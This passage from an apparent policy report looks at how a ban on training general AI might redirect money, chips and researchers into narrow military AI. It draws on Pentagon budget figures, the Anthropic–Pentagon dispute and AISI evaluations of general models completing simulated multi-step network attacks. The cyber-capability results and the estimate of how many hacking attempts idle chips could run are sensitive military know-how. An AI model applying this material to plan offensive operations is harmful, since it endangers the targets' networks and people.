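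Several similar figures are in circulation, and they are easy to confuse.

| Requested for 2027 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $53.6 billion | Drone Dominance, an initiative funded entirely through reconciliation, with $14.4 billion of it for defences against drones |
| $54.6 billion | DAWG, which is Drone Dominance plus $1 billion from the ordinary budget |
| $54.0 billion | All autonomous and remotely operated systems across the armed forces, without defences against drones |
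| $74.6 billion | The $54.0 billion plus $20.6 billion for all defences against drones |

The last figure, $75 billion for drones, appears in headlines such as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

DAWG's increase greatly exaggerates the growth in the whole category, because the Pentagon put nearly all the new money into one small office. For fiscal 2026 it had asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. The 2027 request was therefore about four and a half times the previous one. Without Drone Dominance it comes to $21 billion, a rise of 27 percent. (The comparison is rough, since officials may have drawn the categories differently in the two years.)

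Officials gave partly inconsistent descriptions of the money. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said it was "all going into existing systems and technologies", and that support for factories was separate. But the department's own description of Drone Dominance includes domestic production capacity. DAWG's money was also all in the research and development account. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who briefed reporters with Hurst, said that drone designs now change within weeks, and that the Pentagon can use research money to buy equipment as long as it doesn't buy a large lot of one thing. The account is therefore a poor measure of how much research the Pentagon planned. Hurst's remark suggests that most of the money would buy and adapt existing drones, continuing an earlier trend.

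### Computers and general models

The Pentagon made a separate request of $58.5 billion for AI and for the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons. Most of it, $46 billion, is for the AI Arsenal, a set of government-owned data centres and supercomputers that the armed forces would share with the intelligence agencies. Some reports gave a smaller figure, such as the $29.5 billion in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026). RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency that went through the budget documents, found that this sum was only for supercomputers and chips. The rest of the $46 billion is $12.3 billion for data centres and $4.2 billion for related equipment.

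Narrow AI seems unlikely to need so much hardware. One H100 is enough to train a modest target recogniser, and $29.5 billion would buy more than 900,000 at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16. If they could all work on one training run, they would pass the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty in less than twenty minutes. Some of the chips would no doubt run narrow models on huge amounts of imagery, or do scientific simulation. But the Department of War writes of becoming "AI-first" and giving its whole workforce the latest commercial models through a platform called GenAI.mil, so general models are probably the main reason for the purchase.

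The Pentagon's contracts with the companies that develop those models are tiny by comparison. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Actual spending may be far lower. The contract notice for OpenAI recorded just under $2 million committed at signing, about 1 percent of the maximum. Later payments are hard to add up because the armed forces can also get the same models through cloud companies and other contractors. Price is also a bad measure of use, because in August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's access for $1.

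### How much of the request is narrow?

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) breaks Drone Dominance into five parts. The table lists them with the main AI items from the wider request. The sorting in the last column is inferred from short official descriptions.

| Item | $ billion | Probable group |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanned aircraft, boats and vehicles | 16.9 | Hardware |
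| Defences against drones at more than 250 sites | 14.4 | Mostly hardware |
| Supply network, including leased sites and thousands of containers | 13.5 | Hardware |
| Training, exercises and staff | 4.3 | None of the three |
| Software for controlling drones in groups | 4.5 | Mostly narrow AI |
| AI Arsenal | 46.0 | Probably mostly general models |
| Adding AI to existing platforms and office systems | 6.8 | Mixed |
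| Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network | 2.3 | Mixed |
| AI research | 2.2 | Unclear |

Only the $4.5 billion for drone software, about 4 percent of the $110.9 billion in the table, is recognisably narrow. Even this is uncertain, because the money pays not only for interfaces and testing but also for "intent-based tasking", in which a commander states a goal and software works out the steps. Engineers might well use a general model for that. If all the mixed and unclear items were also narrow, the narrow total would be $15.8 billion, or 14 percent.

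The true figure could be higher still, because the drones and interceptors contain narrow software that the Pentagon doesn't price separately. If that software made up a tenth of the $31.3 billion for unmanned vehicles and defences against drones, it would add about $3 billion. The $75 billion for drones shouldn't be counted as spending on narrow AI, because most of it is for hardware that a state could buy in large numbers without much AI.

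A ban on general AI wouldn't restrict the containers or the airframes, but it could make much of the AI Arsenal pointless if the Pentagon meant to use it for training new general models. Total spending on "military AI" might then fall after a ban while the narrow part grew, and an analyst who looked only at the total would miss the shift to narrow AI.

The request identifies spending on cyber weapons less clearly than spending on drones. It includes $20.5 billion for cyberspace activities, which covers defending networks and infrastructure as well as disrupting an enemy's operations. There is no public figure for the share that uses AI. A further $500 million for what the Pentagon calls pace-setting projects would go partly to automating work that supports cyber operations and partly to AI-written intelligence reports. Both tasks involve a lot of language, so general models may already do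 much of this work.

### What had Congress enacted by December 2026?

As of early December, Congress had not passed a defence spending bill for fiscal 2027. A stopgap law was funding the government at largely 2026 levels until 11 December, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Unless DAWG had an exemption, it was therefore operating at a rate of roughly $226 million a year. The White House budget office was preparing for another stopgap, to last until 31 March. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) lists submarines, missile defence and a new battleship among the exceptions the office requested, but mentions none for drones or AI.

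The reconciliation bill had worse prospects. Republicans had lost both chambers in the November elections and had only weeks left to pass it. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that the bill appeared to have hit a dead end. Without the bill, the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance and the $46 billion for the AI Arsenal would be funded only to the extent that Congress moved them into the ordinary budget.

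Congressional committees had proposed moving very little of the drone money into the base budget. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reported that in June the House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for DAWG and criticised the use of reconciliation as "risky and uncoordinated". In November Republicans on the Senate committee released a bill that would give DAWG an additional $3 billion. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, this was meant to build more of the drone effort into the base budget. If the $3 billion was on top of the $1 billion in the ordinary request, DAWG would get $4 billion, which is 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted but about 18 times DAWG's 2026 budget.

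Money that Congress approves can take years to reach a factory. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the Pentagon had committed only half the funds from the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after it passed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that without reconciliation money "we just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast". Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds* reported that the department might then favour cheap autonomous weapons over more elaborate ones, so drones could get a larger share of a smaller budget.

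### China

China publishes its total defence budget but doesn't break it down by technology, so outside researchers have turned to procurement notices, in which military units and defence companies announce what they want to buy or who won a contract. The best-known estimate comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy examined 343 contracts for AI equipment from 2020 and estimated that the armed forces were spending $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year on AI, or roughly 1 to 1.5 percent of the official defence budget. Autonomous vehicles were the largest category, so the estimate has the same problem with hardware as the American figures.

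A later study from the same centre, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), found 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, or about 119 a month, compared with 43 a month in the 2020 sample. The studies used different rules for choosing notices, and the number that Chinese units publish can change for reasons unrelated to how much they buy, so these figures don't establish that purchases nearly tripled. Contracts also vary enormously in size, and many notices omit the price.

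Procurement notices are better evidence of what Chinese officers want than of what they spend. They can show that a unit was looking for software to recognise ships, and which companies won the work. They leave out classified purchases, salaries, and research inside state laboratories, which together may make up most of the spending. A tender may also never lead to a contract. Chinese officials use the word "intelligent" freely, so keyword searches probably count some ordinary equipment as AI.

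China's military procurement notices only occasionally indicate whether the AI being bought is narrow or general. In October 2025 Reuters reported that it had seen a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models, which are general. Most notices name a task and let the supplier choose the method. A supplier asked to sort intelligence reports, for example, could use either kind of AI. Nobody outside China can say with confidence whether its narrow military AI is growing faster than its military use of general models.

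### Britain and the intelligence agencies

In its *Strategic Defence Review* of June 2025 and related announcements, the British government promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems during the current Parliament, or about £1 billion a year if spread over four years. It promised about £1 billion more for a "digital targeting web", a network meant to pass information from any sensor to any suitable weapon. The money for autonomous systems is probably mostly for hardware. The targeting web is closer to narrow AI, but much of its cost will be for communications and for making old equipment share data. These figures are for planned spending and don't show what the ministry has paid.

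Much less is public about spending on intelligence and surveillance. The United States spent $106.3 billion on intelligence in fiscal 2024, with $76.5 billion for national programmes and $29.8 billion for military ones. The government publishes these two totals but almost nothing about how the money is spent. Britain publishes one combined figure for its three main agencies. In China, local police forces buy many of their own cameras and face-recognition systems, so surveillance spending is spread across the budgets of thousands of local governments.

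This gap matters for the forecast because surveillance is one of the areas states would be freest to expand under a ban. An intelligence agency could triple its spending on face recognition and cut something else to keep its published total the same. Researchers would have to rely on leaks, company accounts or local tenders, none of which would give a reliable trend.

### Private money is on another scale

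Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. This is almost ten times the Pentagon's total request for drones and drone defences, and sixteen times its request for the AI Arsenal. Congress had not approved either request.

The $725 billion includes spending on things other than general AI, such as warehouses, ordinary cloud computing, and narrow AI like the software that chooses advertisements. It leaves out what companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic spend on staff and rented computers, though some of that rent pays for the same data centres. A fair estimate of the four companies' spending on general AI would be lower than $725 billion, but even a third of that figure would be more than three times the drone request.

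Because of this difference in scale, a low displacement ratio could accompany a very fast military build-up. Suppose a ban cut private spending on general AI by $300 billion a year and caused governments to add $30 billion to narrow military AI. The displacement ratio would be 0.1. But if the United States now plans to spend $16 billion on narrow military AI, the top of the range above, and it accounted for all of the increase, that budget would nearly triple. Governments do not control the $300 billion, and whether any of those private resources would also move into military work is a separate question.

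### Growth before any ban

Narrow military AI already appears to be growing fast in the United States, and probably in China, even though no restriction on general AI is in force. The American evidence doesn't depend on the reconciliation bill. The House committee's $1 billion would be more than four times DAWG's 2026 budget, and the Pentagon's request for drones and drone defences rose by about a quarter even excluding Drone Dominance. Officials gave reasons unrelated to limits on general AI. Whitney pointed to Ukraine, where both sides use cheap drones in large numbers and change them within weeks.

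A further rise in spending after a ban would therefore not by itself prove displacement. The 2027 budget shows how hard it would be to choose a baseline. Suppose a ban takes effect in 2028 and Congress gives DAWG $20 billion that year. That would look like a fivefold jump caused by the ban if compared with the $4 billion in the Senate bill, but like a cut of more than 60 percent if compared with the $54.6 billion the Pentagon requested when no ban was in prospect.

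## Are narrow military systems a substitute for general AI, or do they depend on it?

A ban on general AI would make narrow military systems more valuable if they can do the same work as general models, but it would hinder any that engineers need general models to build or run.

Both effects can occur at once, so spending and capability may move in opposite directions. Suppose a ban leads a ministry to raise its budget for narrow AI by 50 percent, but without newer general models to help, each dollar buys 40 percent less capability. The ministry would end up with 10 percent less capability than if there were no ban (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9), even though the displacement ratio would be positive.

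The effect on military systems also depends a good deal on whether the ban covers the use of general models or, like the MIRI draft treaty, only new training. If it covers only new training, systems that run on existing general models would keep working but would miss any later improvement.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. That would make it hard to restrict one without the other. But military uses vary a lot, and an interceptor that shoots down rockets has little in common with a program that drafts intelligence reports.

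### Drone guidance and target recognition

General models seem to play little part in steering weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier models were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", which choose and attack targets with no human involved. He contrasted these with the partly autonomous weapons that Ukraine already uses. The claim helped his case, because he was defending limits on how the Pentagon could use his company's model, Claude. But companies don't often tell a large customer that their product isn't good enough. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* similarly explains that Claude summarises information for the Pentagon but "can't pull a trigger".

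Jamming can cut a drone's radio link, so its guidance software often has to run on a small onboard computer. A large general model would be too slow on that computer and use too much power.

Some narrow weapons have worked for decades without a person aiming them. Kelly (2025), in *National Security & Defense*, cites Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, and the US Navy's close-in guns, which fire at incoming missiles. People can't react fast enough to these threats, but the situations are well defined, so engineers can prepare for them. The navy's Phalanx gun entered service in 1980 and Iron Dome in 2011, long before general models were useful. These weapons are weaker evidence about whether narrow systems can do harder jobs. A rocket on a known path is much easier to identify than a camouflaged vehicle, and a drone hunting soldiers might have to recognise that one of them is surrendering.

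A cap on general AI would leave nearly all of today's weapon guidance in place and could increase spending on it. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making general models reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon declined. A ban would rule out that approach, so an army that wanted autonomous weapons would have to rely on narrow software.

### Signals and image analysis

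The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use narrow image-recognition models to find vehicles, buildings and people in drone video. It has since grown into Maven Smart System, a platform operated by the software company Palantir that American forces use to organise intelligence. The Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, summarising a BBC report of October 2026, says analysts used Maven to look through satellite images and drone footage. The data then went to Claude and other large language models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for senior officers.

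Narrow models can still do detection, and Maven did it for years without Claude. General models add the ability to combine a picture with an intercepted message and an old report, and to explain in plain language what they have in common. People familiar with the Pentagon's work told the BBC that Claude was a critical tool for sorting vast quantities of information, according to MyJoyOnline's reprint of the BBC report, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

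Signals intelligence probably also includes some tasks that narrow models can do and others that need general ones. A narrow model can learn to recognise a radar by its pulses or match a recorded voice. Working out what two people mean when they avoid naming what they are discussing takes much broader knowledge. After a cap on general AI, agencies could keep improving the narrow models, but for tasks that need broader knowledge they would depend on general models trained before the cap.

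### Mass surveillance

Police can identify faces and number plates with narrow AI, and did so before general models existed. Kelly notes that the Chinese government counts its regime's stability as part of national security, and that AI is very useful to it for domestic surveillance, information control and suppressing dissent. A ban on general AI would not affect the cameras or most of the software that processes their images.

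General models could add the ability to make sense of records from many sources. Amodei points out that the American government can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but he warns that powerful AI could automatically assemble them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, on a massive scale. Narrow software can join records that share a name or telephone number, but it is worse at reading a million private messages and picking out the people who are losing faith in the government.

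It is hard to tell how much surveillance already relies on general models. Platformer reports that three American labour unions sued two federal departments in October 2025, alleging mass surveillance with AI-powered tools that singled people out for their views, but "AI-powered" could describe narrow or general models. Under a ban, a state could probably still expand identification and tracking considerably, and use general models that predate the ban to read what it collected.

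### Cyber operations

Cyber operations depend on general models more clearly than any other military use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated attack on a company's network with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete control. It estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in April 2026. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. The results for the newer version of Mythos come from a later post, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

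| General model | Attempts | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 10 | 6 |

In AISI's first published result for GPT-5.5, the model finished two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The newer Mythos was also the first model to finish a second simulation, involving industrial equipment, which it did in three of ten attempts.

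With only ten attempts each, the difference between three completions and six could easily be chance. The wider trend is more convincing. No model could do AISI's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, and a year later Mythos succeeded at 73 percent of them. However, the simulated networks were easier than real ones because the model started with access, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI says it can't be sure that Mythos could attack a well-defended system.

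These tests compared general models with one another, so they don't show how a specialised system would do. Two contests held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, give a rough idea. In 2016 seven machines found, exploited and repaired software flaws without human help. They used purpose-built analysis tools and no language models, on a simplified operating system made for the contest. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, finalists combined tools of that kind with commercial general models to find and repair flaws in real open-source software. The organisers wanted contestants to use such models, and AI companies supplied them, so their use doesn't prove they were necessary. Neither contest tested a long intrusion into a network, but together they suggest that specialist tools can handle part of the job and that general models help when the software is real and varied.

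The American government's behaviour also suggests that narrow military systems depend on general AI. In October 2026, 17 former national security officials criticised the Pentagon's decision to stop using Anthropic's products. They cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos as a sign of what it might lose, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

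A cap on new training would slow all this but wouldn't reverse it. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that trend would otherwise continue for two more years, making the tasks about 34 times as long, a cap would prevent most of that growth. But states would keep the models they had and could run them for longer. AISI let the models process up to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt, and expects performance to keep improving with more. A government with plenty of chips could therefore get better results from an old model without any further training.

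### Planning and command support

Narrow software has helped with military planning since at least the 1991 Gulf War, when American forces used a program called DART to schedule the transport of troops and equipment. Such programs work well when planners can state the problem in numbers, such as how many tanks must reach a port by a given day.

Newer projects are broader. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project involving Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. It is meant to give planners AI-assisted planning, decision support and automated workflows as conditions change. A planner might ask such a system to read a commander's orders, compare them with the latest intelligence and propose several courses of action, which requires knowledge of geography, politics, equipment and language. Amodei lists operational planning among the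 Pentagon's existing uses of Claude.

Demand may be even stronger in China. Kelly describes the "five incapables", an official Chinese phrase for commanders who can't judge a situation, understand their orders, make operational decisions, deploy forces or manage the unexpected. He worries that an army with so little recent combat experience might rely too heavily on AI advice, though he acknowledges that its public doctrine rules this out. If he is right, China would be reluctant to give up general models that advise commanders, and a narrow scheduling program would be a poor replacement for them.

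### Weapons design and simulation

Physics simulation, which American laboratories already rely on to maintain nuclear warheads, doesn't need general AI. Narrow models can speed up particular calculations, as AlphaFold did for predicting protein shapes, and a cap on general AI would leave most of these models legal.

General models can help engineers write simulation code, choose which designs to try and interpret the results. Amodei says that Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models in the American national laboratories, and that security agencies use Claude for "modeling and simulation". That phrase could refer to designing a weapon, or to simulating a battle or a supply chain. There is too little public evidence to say how much general models speed up weapons designers' work.

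### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove Anthropic's Claude, a general model that its staff were using every day and the first such model approved for classified military networks. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February an official admitted to Axios that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because other companies were "just behind" on specialised government uses (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

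On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the Pentagon six months to stop using its products. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Two sources told CBS News that American forces used Claude in the attack despite the ban and were still using it afterwards.

A Pentagon memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove Claude, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, exemptions were possible only for critical work for which "no viable alternative exists". The memo doesn't describe what Claude did in those systems, which could have been anything from analysing threats to summarising maintenance records. Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at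 nominal cost during the change (Amodei, 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*).

In the first weeks, staff went back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel instead of using the model, according to an official quoted in *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Military Times. Developers stood to lose the AI agents they had built to sift data. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, and one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

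The Pentagon replaced Claude with other general models. By 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Claude and Maven had moved months earlier. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as saying Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better and found xAI's Grok much faster. He said the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model", and his solution was to buy several.

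Accounts conflict on how smoothly the replacement went. On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, but people familiar with the matter said Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, then said the change had no operational impact. Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, points out that Sankar was speaking as a military contractor whose own platform had included Claude. Sankar and Michael had good reason to describe the change as easy, and Anthropic had reason to stress how much the Pentagon needed it.

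In court, the government justified the designation partly by the danger that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during active operations. A refusal could endanger lives in this way only if forces were relying on the model while they fought. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a federal appeals court found the concern reasonable and upheld the exclusion on 25 September, although a California judge had ruled against the Pentagon under a different law in August. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not answered by 20 November, according to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026).

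The episode shows strong demand for general models in intelligence and planning, but it tested the Pentagon's dependence on one supplier, not on general AI, because the Pentagon could switch to equally general competitors. A ban on using any general model would rule out those competitors too, and the return to Excel is the closest available example of what that would look like. A ban on training new models would be much milder, since the Pentagon could keep using the versions of ChatGPT, Grok and other models that existed when the ban took effect.

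### How far could armies adapt old general models?

A state that kept an old general model could train it further on military documents or connect it to databases of current intelligence. It could also give the model tools, such as mapping software or a battle simulator, and let it work through a task in many steps. Whether this stayed legal would depend on the treaty's rules for models descended from general ones.

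Most armies would run out of useful documents to train on before they reached the limit on computation. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. The MIRI draft allows 10^22 FLOP without oversight, enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 billion tokens. That is roughly 12 billion words, more than twice the length of English Wikipedia. With the inspectors' approval, the ministry could train on ten times as much.

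Companies already sell adapted models. Anthropic has supplied custom models to national security agencies, and NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* describes how Palantir builds "mission-specific" AI for American agencies on Nemotron, a family of open models that anyone can download. This is the vendor's own account, so it is evidence that such products exist but not that they work well. If a later treaty banned old models, downloaded copies would be hard to recall.

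Further training can improve a model a great deal. AISI stresses that the newer Mythos Preview was a later version of the same model, and that big improvements don't always need a new release. It doesn't say how much extra computation that version took, and the amount might have exceeded the draft treaty's limits.

Armed forces have also not yet made full use of the models they have. An American official told Vincent that work that would take four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official blamed restrictions on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, where users couldn't build agents or connect a model to their email. This is one person's estimate, but removing such restrictions wouldn't require training new models. Military use of general AI could keep growing for some years after a ban because organisations were still learning to use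 what they had.

However, adaptation mostly applies a model's existing abilities to a new subject, so a model that is too unreliable to control a weapon would probably remain so.

### Building narrow systems with general models

General models also speed up the development of narrow systems that don't contain them. Pentagon staff used Claude Code widely to write software, according to Military Times, and Maven contained workflows that developers had built with it. The finished software can run without Claude, but writing the next version without it would take longer.

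General models can help with training data too. To make a drone recognise a new type of vehicle, engineers need many pictures with the vehicle marked. At 30 seconds per picture, a person would need about four years of full-time work to mark a million. If a general model marks them all and a person checks one in twenty at the same speed, the checking takes about ten weeks. Engineers then train a small model on the marked pictures and load it onto the drone. A general model can also write invented messages or reports to train a narrow text classifier.

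The saving is smaller if the general model makes many mistakes, because the small model learns them. Mistakes are likely on material that is rare on the public internet, such as infrared images of camouflaged launchers. Armies already have people who can label such images, and may have little choice but to rely on them for images from the most secret sensors.

A ban on new training would let engineers keep using existing models, so narrow development would continue at about its present speed instead of accelerating. A ban that also removed those models would slow it down. So even drone guidance, the best substitute among the six domains, is only partly independent of general AI.

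The ratings below apply if new training is banned but states can keep their existing models. "Substitute" means narrow AI could do most of the work that general AI might otherwise have done, and "dependent" means progress relies mainly on better general models.

| Domain | What would remain under a cap | Rating | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone guidance and target recognition | Nearly everything in use, with freedom to improve it | Substitute | Moderate; little is public about the software in current drones |
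| Signals and image analysis | Narrow detectors, with old general models to combine and summarise their findings | Mixed | Moderate for images, from press accounts of Maven; weak for signals |
| Mass surveillance | Face recognition and tracking, with old general models to read and link records | Mixed | Weak; states rarely disclose which models they use |
| Cyber operations | Old general models, run for longer, and specialist tools for parts of the job | Dependent | Strong that general models are capable; weak on how close specialists could come |
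| Planning and command support | Scheduling and logistics software, and old general models as advisers | Dependent | Moderate; most accounts come from interested parties |
| Weapons design and simulation | Physics simulations and narrow design models, with old general models to write code | Mixed | Weak |

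## Where would the researchers and chips idled by a ban go?

A ban on training new general models would leave investors with money to invest elsewhere, data centres with spare chips, and thousands of researchers whose speciality had become illegal. Armed forces could get the chips fairly easily but would have limited use for them, and most of the money would go to other industries. It is much harder to predict how many researchers would move into military work.

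### Private money and public money

The US government paid for both the launchers that SALT I froze and the weapons it left unrestricted, so the Pentagon could ask Congress to move money from one to the other. But private investors fund most general AI, because they expect to sell the results. If a ban removed that prospect, they would look for the next best return, perhaps in other software, power stations or government bonds. Buying bonds might make government borrowing slightly cheaper, but Congress would still have to decide to spend more on defence.

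Some investors would buy into defence companies. Anduril, an American maker of autonomous weapons, raised $2.5 billion privately in June 2025. Such companies sell mainly to governments, so their investors are betting on future orders. Private money can speed up a weapon's development by paying for a prototype or a factory before Congress has ordered anything, but it can't replace government orders.

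A ban could even leave governments with less money to spend. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and lower profits would reduce tax revenue. They also suggest that the American government could use compulsory purchase to gather chips into monitored sites, which would require it to compensate the AI companies that own them.

Private losses would more plausibly lead to military spending through lobbying. Companies with half-empty data centres would ask for defence contracts, and a government worried about a slump might agree, much as Baldwin hoped in 1923 that building cruisers would create work for naval yards. The SALT pattern would also apply to the Pentagon's own spending on general AI. If a ban made part of the planned AI Arsenal pointless, officials could ask Congress to let them spend that money on permitted systems.

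### How many chips could narrow AI use?

Under the draft, companies would keep their chips and could keep running existing models under inspection. Some owners of small clusters would have to move them into a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Running existing models would take up a good deal of the capacity now used for training, particularly if lower prices led customers to use them more. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors couldn't confirm.

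Training narrow military models would absorb very little. The table assumes that each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. (Scher and colleagues' own times are about two and a half times shorter, because they assume faster but less precise 8-bit arithmetic.)

| Number of H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP, where oversight begins | Time to 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
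| 128 | 2.3 days | 7 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

A data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete about 1,260 training runs a year at the ceiling. Suppose a defence ministry trains 100 narrow models a year with 10^22 FLOP each, and uses nine times as much computation on failed experiments. The whole programme would take 10^25 FLOP, which this data centre could supply in three days. A state with only 10,000 chips, each a quarter as fast, would need about four months. Narrow military AI could therefore use only a small part of today's chips, and a shortage of chips is unlikely to be what limits it now.

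Technical restrictions on idle chips would hardly change this. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose limiting how fast data can move into and out of a group of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. They could still run existing models but could not usefully join a large training run. According to the table, though, such a group could train a 10^22 FLOP target recogniser in a little over two days.

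Spare data-centre chips also wouldn't help much inside weapons. An H100 can draw 700 watts, far too much for a small drone's onboard computer.

Idle chips would be more useful for running old general models, above all in cyber operations. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations per token. A hacking attempt of 100 million tokens, the limit in the AI Security Institute's tests, would take 2 × 10^19 operations, or about 14 hours on one H100. At that rate, 100,000 chips could make about 170,000 attempts a day. Chips are much less efficient at generating text than at training models, so 17,000 attempts a day may be more realistic, though that would still be a formidable campaign.

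This surplus might not last. AI chips typically work for only a few years, according to Scher and colleagues. Their draft treaty lets factories keep making chips, but its governing council could limit yearly production to replacements and modest growth.

### What does hold narrow military AI back?

Suitable data is one constraint on military AI. A ministry can't train a model to recognise camouflaged launchers without pictures of them, however many chips it rents. Ukraine has an unusual advantage. The founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had collected two million hours of battlefield footage since 2022. A country at peace has to stage exercises, buy data from an ally or make artificial images.

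Armed forces then have to test the result. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, calls for realistic testing and, for many systems, review by senior officials before development and again before use. Engineers can do some of the testing in simulation, where extra chips help, but they still need ranges, aircraft and people to check how a weapon behaves in smoke or under jamming.

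Buying and installing software also takes time. Idle chips would not speed up the certification of a replacement for Claude, or help the Pentagon spend money that Congress has already approved. The evidence doesn't measure how much each obstacle slows narrow AI, but taken together it suggests that more computing power would do little by itself to speed it up.

These limits can loosen quickly in a war, as the weekly changes to Ukrainian drones show. Loosening them depends heavily on skilled people who can build simulators, clean data and connect a model to an old radio, so idle researchers could matter more to a military build-up than idle chips.

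### Would the researchers follow?

Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could do the restricted research. They count about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to building frontier models. If a tenth of the 5,000 moved into defence, armed forces would gain 500 unusually able engineers.

Low pay now keeps many AI researchers out of government work. American civil servants on the main federal pay scale earn less than $200,000 a year, while leading AI researchers can earn millions. Contractors can offer more than the government, and a ban would narrow the gap, because companies pay so much partly because they hope to win the race to general AI.

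The researchers' skills would transfer only in part. Experience coordinating training across 50,000 chips is of little use for fitting a target recogniser onto a drone. But someone with that experience may also know how to compress a large model into a small one or train an agent by trial and error, which are both useful for narrow weapons.

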